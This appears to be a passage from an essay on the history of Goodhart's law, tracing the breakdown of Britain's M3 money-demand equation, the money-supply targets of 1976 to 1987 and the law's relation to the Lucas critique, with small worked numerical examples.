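Goodhart based his remark on a comparison between countries. Between 1972 and 1974, equations for the demand for money broke down in most developed economies, including one that Stephen Goldfeld had published for the United States in 1973. According to *Whither Now?*, the equation that broke down most was almost always the one for the measure of money that the country's central bank preferred.

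If this is right, it is better evidence for the law than the British case alone. The oil shock, high inflation and sharp movements in interest rates could have disrupted every money equation, but they do not obviously explain why the equation for the preferred measure would do worst. However, Goodhart gave no count of countries or table of errors in either of his later accounts, and the evidence covers only about three years. Central banks also study their preferred measure most closely, so they may be more likely to notice when its equation fails. A better test would compare the same type of money across several countries, some where the central bank used it to guide policy and some where it did not.

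His two accounts also differ on how central banks used the monetary measures. In *Whither Now?* he called the measures preferred indicators. In the later account he called them targets, and included Britain among the countries that adopted one in the early 1970s. But by his own chronology, West Germany's Bundesbank was the first central bank to publish a monetary target, in 1974, followed by the US Federal Reserve in 1975 and Britain in 1976. The breakdowns of 1972 to 1974 therefore mostly came before the targets. Radix UK's *Goodhart's Law and the multiple covid cock-ups* describes bankers changing their behaviour to please their superiors and meet the target, which cannot be right for Britain.

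### Did M3 fail because the Bank used it for control?

Britain had no published target, so "control" could mean several things. The Bank used M3 as its main guide to monetary conditions. After the 1971 reform, an internal Monetary Review Committee examined the banks' figures each month, and its conclusions went to the Governors and then to the Treasury. The Bank raised interest rates and called for Special Deposits partly to slow the growth of money, and at the end of 1973 it introduced the corset.

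Most of this was too weak or too late to have broken the equation. *The long road to 1981* concludes that the authorities seemed to care little about any form of monetary control before 1974. The corset acted directly on deposits, but only the last of the ten quarters in Hacche's forecast test came after its introduction. Special Deposits are the best candidate, because banks responded to them by bidding for more wholesale deposits, which helped to increase M3 when the aim was to restrain it. But M3 had already begun to outgrow the forecasts in the last quarter of 1971, before the Bank had tried to restrain it under the new system.

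Control can also make a relationship disappear from the data when nobody's behaviour has changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the demand for money in billions of pounds is always:

M = 0.25Y − 2r

If income, Y, rises by £8 billion, people want £2 billion more money. A central bank that wants to keep the money stock, M, constant can raise the interest rate, r, by one percentage point, which reduces demand for money by £2 billion. If it does this every time, a statistician will see income and interest rates change while M does not, and may conclude that neither affects M. But the old equation would still predict M correctly, because people behave as they did before. In Britain the old equation's forecasts of M3 were badly wrong, so successful control cannot explain the errors.

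### Was M3 a lucky choice that ran out of luck?

Goodhart's later account contains another possible explanation, which does not require anyone to react to policy. He thought each country tended to choose the measure of money that had the most stable relationship with national income up to that time. The relationship is likely to be less stable after a measure is chosen this way.

If a central bank has three equally reliable measures, luck alone will make one of them fit best in the years it studies. If that luck follows a normal distribution, the best of the three will on average look 0.85 standard deviations better than it really is. This advantage does not last, so the chosen measure will on average deteriorate more than the others, but only to their level. Selection can therefore explain why the preferred measure's performance fell the most, but not why it would end up worse than the others.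 Goodhart's phrase "broke down most emphatically" could mean either.

The explanation may work for other countries, but it suits Britain poorly. M3 had fitted no better than M1 in the 1970 study. A senior Bank of England official did say in a 1973 speech, *Does the money supply really matter*, that the choice of a measure depended partly on finding "reasonably stable relationships" in past data, but the speech also listed the availability of statistics as a factor. The Bank's *Setting monetary objectives* attributes the preference for broad money to its links with the fiscal and credit figures, and to the limits on domestic credit that came with the IMF's loans. After 1971, the errors for M3 were also much larger than those for M1, a wider gap than the loss of a lucky advantage would produce.

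### Or did the reform change what M3 was?

The third explanation is that the 1971 reform led banks to pay market rates on the large deposits in M3. This explains why the trouble started early, why it was concentrated in companies' deposits and why M1 had a better record, but it leaves much of the growth in M3 unexplained.

In *Whither Now?* Goodhart himself attributed much of the breakdown to the change of regime, which had encouraged banks to offer much more attractive deposits. He also mentioned his critics' view that monetary policy had simply been too lax.

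The failure of the M3 equation fits the 1975 wording awkwardly, because it did not depend on any pressure that the Bank put on the relationship between M3, income and interest rates. If the Bank had ended the cartel purely to make banking more efficient, and had paid no attention to the money supply, banks would still have competed for deposits and the equation would probably still have failed.

The version in *Whither Now?* fits better. The Bank did "seek to rely on" the equation, because it argued that the apparent stability of the demand for money made it safe to remove the controls under which it had collected the data, though this was only one of the reasons for the reform.

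## Money-supply targets and Chrystal and Mizen's retrospective, 1976 to 2003

Britain published its first money-supply target in July 1976, a year after the Sydney conference and more than four years after M3 began to grow faster than the Bank's equation predicted. West Germany, the United States, Switzerland and Canada already had targets. Fixed exchange rates had collapsed, and monetarists, who blamed inflation on excessive growth of the money supply, wanted governments to commit to a published target for money instead.

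Most senior British officials disliked the idea of money targets. Hotson (2010), who joined the Bank as an economist in 1978, recounts in *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* that the Deputy Governor, Jasper Hollom, told the Chancellor in 1975 that targets were not really worthwhile. The Governor, Gordon Richardson, was one of the few senior people at the Bank who favoured them, and Goodhart was another, up to a point. The failure of the M3 equation had left Goodhart unwilling to run policy on a money target alone, but he saw some use in publishing a figure for money growth that fitted the government's plans for national income. He argued that politicians nearly always wanted to put off a rise in interest rates, and that a target would make that harder.

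### From Healey's forecast to the Medium-Term Financial Strategy

A run on the pound, which lost about a quarter of its value by the end of 1976, led the government to publish money-supply targets. In July the Chancellor, Denis Healey, said that M3 should grow by about 12 per cent in 1976/77. In December, when Britain borrowed from the IMF again, he gave a range of 9 to 13 per cent for £M3, alongside the Fund's ceiling on domestic credit expansion. Healey later wrote that he had published the targets "largely to placate the financial markets" and had never accepted the theories of Milton Friedman, the leading monetarist.

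Accounts differ on whether these targets relied on a stable demand for money, which affects whether Goodhart's law applies to them. Hotson says they did not. In 1977 Coghlan and a colleague, Lesley Smith, reported inside the Bank that they could find no simple equation for M3, and officials forecast £M3 from its accounting breakdown instead. Hotson calls the target a useful "conceit" for restraining public spending. Wood, in *The Monetary Policy Decision Process in the United Kingdom*, gives more weight to the Bank's studies of 1970 and 1972, which had spread the view that the demand for money was stable.

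Officials could use the breakdown to work out how to reach a given figure for £M3, but not to predict how that figure would affect prices. For that, they needed velocity to be fairly predictable. Bank of England Governor Robin Leigh-Pemberton acknowledged in a 1984 lecture, *Some aspects of UK monetary policy*, that the authorities had adopted targets in the belief that it would be. So the targets did depend on a regularity, though a looser one than the 1970 equation.

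In November 1977 the Bank proposed a target for M1 as well, because M1 still looked the more predictable measure. The Treasury resisted, and one of its officials, Michael Bridgeman, observed that a target for M1 would give the Bank much more say over interest rates.

Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives won the election of May 1979, and in March 1980 they announced the Medium-Term Financial Strategy. It set a target range of 7 to 11 per cent for £M3 growth in 1980/81 and lowered it by a percentage point a year, to 4 to 8 per cent in 1983/84. Retail prices were then rising by almost 20 per cent a year, whereas inflation had been 13 per cent when Healey's target was 12 per cent. According to *The 1981 Budget*, many senior officials had already concluded that nobody could control broad money tightly in an economy as open as Britain's. Goodhart and others warned ministers that the link between £M3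 and national income was too unreliable for them to depend on it so heavily. Ministers wanted the policy to look firm, and they published the figures without caveats.

### Why £M3 overshot while inflation fell

| Target year | Range for £M3 | Growth of £M3 | Retail price inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977/78 | 9–13% | 14% from July 1977 to June 1978 | 18% in June 1977, about 8% in April 1978 |
| 1980/81 | 7–11% | far above the range, with nearly 5% in a single month | 22% in May 1980, 13% in January 1981 |
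| 1986/87 | 11–15% | 19% | about 4% or less |

Monetary Frameworks, a research project that classifies countries' monetary policies, counts six missed money-supply targets in the eleven years from 1976/77 to 1986/87. The authorities never hit the target more than two years in a row.

£M3 jumped in 1980 when the corset ended. The Bank had forecast a rise of a little over 2 per cent in the first month as business returned to the banks, but the actual rise was more than double that. Thatcher, on holiday in Switzerland, discussed the figures with monetarist experts before the Bank had a proper chance to explain them. Goodhart recalled that she came home unsure whether the Bank's officials were fools or knaves.

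The end of the corset explains one jump in the money supply, but not years of fast growth. The Bank's lending rate had reached 17 per cent in November 1979, but this did little to reduce borrowing in the short run. Companies in a recession needed loans to pay the higher interest and to finance goods they could not sell. Savers had reason to keep more money in the bank because their deposits began to earn more than inflation, which had seldom happened in the 1970s. In 1981 and 1982 the banks also moved into mortgages, which increased both their loans and their deposits.

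Inflation fell anyway. High interest rates and North Sea oil pushed up the pound, which made imports cheaper and hurt manufacturers badly. Hotson puts the loss of competitiveness at 40 per cent. Unemployment also weakened the unions. Part of the fall occurred because the June 1979 rise in value added tax, from 8 to 15 per cent, dropped out of the annual comparison a year later.

The trend of velocity had changed too. As an approximation:

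growth of national income = growth of money + growth of velocity

Suppose a government wants national income in current prices to grow by 8 per cent. If velocity rises by 2 per cent a year, money should grow by about 6 per cent. If velocity falls by 2.5 per cent a year, money has to grow by about 10.5 per cent for the same result, and a government still aiming for 6 per cent will believe it is failing. Something like this happened in Britain. In *Criticizing the critics of monetarism*, Congdon estimates that broad money grew more slowly than national income from 1945 to the late 1970s, and 2 or 3 per cent a year faster after 1979. Growth in national income in current prices fell from 20 per cent in 1979/80 to 10 per cent in 1981/82, while £M3 overshot its target.

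### How the government let the targets go

The retreat began within four months, in July 1980, when the Bank cut its lending rate by a point although £M3 was well above its target range. Richardson compared the position to looking out at a park and seeing frost on the trees while the thermometer shows that it is warm, in which case the thermometer is probably broken.

The Chancellor, Geoffrey Howe, nevertheless told Parliament in March 1981 that £M3 would remain the yardstick because it was closely linked to public spending and borrowing (Hansard, 1981). He set a range of 6 to 10 per cent, as planned. In his Budget speech a year later, he set a range of 8 to 12 per cent, where the 1980 plan had implied 5 to 9 (Hansard, 1982). By November 1982 the range also covered narrow money, and a Treasury minister explained that nobody could judge monetary conditions by one aggregate (Hansard, 1982).

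M1 was a target only briefly. Banks had started to pay interest on current accounts, and in 1982 John Trundle, a Bank of England economist, re-estimated the M1 equations and concluded they had become "useless for policy". In 1984 Nigel Lawson, Howe's successor, replaced M1 with M0, which is mostly cash.

Lawson suspended the £M3 target in October 1985. He tried again in 1986 with a much higher range, but £M3 grew by 19 per cent against a ceiling of 15, and he set no target for any measure of broad money in 1987/88 (Hansard 1987). M0 kept a target range of 2 to 6 per cent (1987 Budget speech, Hansard 1987), but in practice the government had turned to the exchange rate and was holding the pound close to the German mark. Canada had given up its own targets in 1982. A Governor of its central bank supposedly said that "we did not leave the monetary aggregates; they left us". In his memoir Goodhart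 credited this to John Crow, but in *Goodhart's law* he credited it to Crow's predecessor, Gerald Bouey.

### What the critics made of Goodhart's remark

Critics of the Thatcher government could use Goodhart's 1975 remark to explain why £M3, which had seemed a fair guide to inflation, stopped being one after ministers made it the centre of policy. The press took up the phrase. In 2006 *The Times* wrote in its obituary of Friedman that Goodhart had undermined monetarism by pointing out that money equations become unstable when they are turned into targets. In *Whatever became of the Monetary Aggregates?*, Goodhart (2007) thought he had received this credit "without much justification".

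The timing fits the critics' argument, since Goodhart himself dated the break in the velocity of £M3 to 1979. But the same government abolished exchange controls that year, which made the corset unworkable, and later freed mortgage lending, both for reasons unrelated to £M3. The target could most clearly have contributed to the breakdown through interest rates. Ministers raised them partly to slow £M3, and higher rates made the deposits in £M3 more attractive to hold. However, the equations for M1 also failed, even though M1 was never more than a secondary target. If targeting had been the main cause, those equations should have held up better.

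Evidence from other countries supports the law somewhat more. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, summarises a 1985 study by Andersen of several developed economies. In each economy, the targeted measure of money had a different relationship with the economy from the untargeted measures. Goodhart had made a similar comparison from memory. However, a different relationship need not be a worse one, and governments do not choose their targets at random.

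### The monetarist answer

Monetarists drew the opposite lesson from the failure of the M3 equation. Congdon points out that £M3 grew by more than 25 per cent a year in the two years to the end of 1973. A boom followed, then retail price inflation that peaked at 26.9 per cent in August 1975. Anyone who had watched broad money and ignored the econometrics would have expected trouble. Goodhart acknowledged that this sequence convinced nearly all British monetarists that broad money was the measure to follow.

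Goodhart cautioned that much of the surge was artificial, because the banks' competition for deposits had added to M3 without adding to spending. Pure round-tripping probably explained little of the growth, and nobody measured the rest of the effect. But even if half of M3's growth between late 1971 and early 1974 was artificial, which is a generous assumption, the other half would still have come to about 14 per cent a year. Goodhart did not press the point very far, and conceded that policy had been much too loose regardless of how reliable the £M3 figures were.

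Broad money was a warning sign in 1972 and 1973, but this does not establish how much of the later inflation money caused. Oil prices also rose steeply at the end of 1973, and inflation went up in many countries.

The later record is mixed. After the jump of 1980, the Bank waited anxiously for several years for the extra money to turn into spending, but it never did. Congdon's case is stronger for the late 1980s. Broad money accelerated in 1986 and 1987. Most forecasters expected a slowdown in 1988, but private domestic demand had its largest rise since the war, and by 1990 inflation was in double figures. Congdon can account for the false alarm of 1980 by the change in velocity, but only with hindsight. A Chancellor in 1980 could not have known whether the extra money would be spent.

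Congdon also argues that a fall in velocity does not prove that the demand for money is unstable, because people may be responding in a stable way to higher real interest rates or cheaper banking. Studies usually found that households, the largest holders of money, went on behaving predictably. He adds that a noisier relationship between money and income can still be informative. If national income tends to rise one for one with money, a forecaster who sees money growth jump from 5 to 15 per cent should still expect much faster income growth, but with less confidence.

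That is right if the one-for-one link survives. But Goodhart's law is about relationships that collapse, which is a much more serious problem than extra noise around an unchanged relationship.

By 2007 the two men were not so far apart in practice. Goodhart said he had been shocked at how easily Conservative governments went from treating broad money as essential to ignoring it. He argued that a central bank can let money grow if people want to hold more of it, but should take notice if it grows because banks have become more willing to lend, since people who previously could not borrow will start to spend. It is hard to tell at the time which of these is causing the growth.

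### Chrystal and Mizen's chapter

The Bank of England held a conference in Goodhart's honour on 15 and 16 November 2001. Bordo and Schwartz's paper for it, *Charles Goodhart's Contributions to the History of Monetary Institutions* (2002), assessed his work as a historian. Chrystal and Mizen contributed "Goodhart's Law: its origins, meaning and implications for monetary policy", which appeared in 2003 as a chapter of *Central Banking, Monetary Theory and Practice*, one of two volumes of conference papers that Mizen edited.

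Later writers cite the chapter more often than they describe it. Goodhart wrote that it "dignified" a remark he had never expected anyone to take seriously. Takeda and Ueda, in a study of the velocity of money in Japan, refer readers to it for a detailed treatment. In their version of the law, the better the control over a measure of money, the more unstable its velocity becomes. Some of this instability would occur even if nobody changed their behaviour. If money and income both grow by 6 per cent one year and 10 per cent the next, velocity stays constant. If the central bank instead holds money growth at 8 per cent in both years and income grows as before, velocity falls by about 2 per cent in the first year and rises by about 2 per cent in the second.

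In the companion volume, Sheng and Tan's *Is there a Goodhart's Law in financial regulation?* (2003) extended the law beyond money to rules for banks. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) also suggests that the law applies to such rules, but it quotes Goodhart's 1997 wording with the page number of the 1975 wording.

### The Lucas critique

Economists usually explain Goodhart's law by comparing it with an argument that the American economist Robert Lucas published in 1976. People's decisions depend partly on their forecasts, which depend on the policy in force. An equation estimated under one policy therefore reflects both their preferences and their forecasts, and it can become inaccurate under another policy even if their preferences stay the same.

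Take an invented example. People hold less money when they expect inflation, because inflation erodes its value:

m = −2πᵉ

Here m is the percentage change in the purchasing power of the money people hold, and πᵉ is the inflation they expect next year. Under the old policy, half of any burst of inflation, π, lasts into the following year, so people expect πᵉ = 0.5π. A statistician who can observe only current inflation will find that:

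m = −2 × 0.5π = −π

Now the central bank adopts a policy of eliminating every burst of inflation within the year, and people believe it, so they expect zero inflation whatever the current rate. If inflation reaches 10 per cent, the old equation predicts that money holdings will fall by 10 per cent, but they do not change. The −2 still holds because people dislike expected inflation as much as before, but the 0.5 has become zero.

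Under Lucas's argument, economists can still make a forecast if they can estimate the −2 separately and work out what people will expect under the new policy. Steele therefore thought Goodhart's law was more pessimistic than Lucas's argument, and suspected Goodhart of overstating it for effect. Sumner, in *Goodhart's Law and NGDP targeting*, calls the law a humorous riff on the Lucas critique.

The Lucas critique, however, applies to some policy changes that Goodhart's law leaves out. In the example, the equation failed even though the central bank never used it to control anything. The 1971 reform was also a change of this kind, though it worked mainly by altering the interest that banks could offer and only partly, if at all, through people's expectations.

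Goodhart thought his law was more general than the Lucas critique in one respect, because authorities that set a target want to be seen to meet it. They may change their own conduct to do so, or ignore it when they notice that the people they regulate are manipulating the figures.

He gave no examples, but the British targets supply some. In the early 1980s the government sold more debt than it needed to cover its borrowing. This practice, known as overfunding, took deposits out of £M3. The Bank defended it as a rational way to offset heavy demand for credit, but Hotson reports allegations that it let company treasurers make money by issuing bills and redepositing the proceeds, which was round-tripping again. After an overshoot, the authorities often measured the next target from the higher level that £M3 had reached. Wood noticed that they also announced each new target before the old one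 expired. He thought they did this deliberately, to avoid a final month in which everyone could see exactly what they had to do. None of this requires the public to change its behaviour, so it falls outside Lucas's argument.

### The law and the European Central Bank

Goodhart returned to the law in a November 2006 article for the *Journal of Common Market Studies*. The European Central Bank had set interest rates for the euro area since 1999, and its strategy had two "pillars", one of which was a separate analysis of money growth. Critics wanted it to drop that pillar. Goodhart asked whether the law could help to explain both the euro area's experience of inflation and the criticism of the bank's strategy. In his February 2007 lecture, he said he had no objection to including the analysis of money in a single forecast for the economy, but he disagreed with the further claim that a central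 bank could set interest rates and virtually ignore the money supply.
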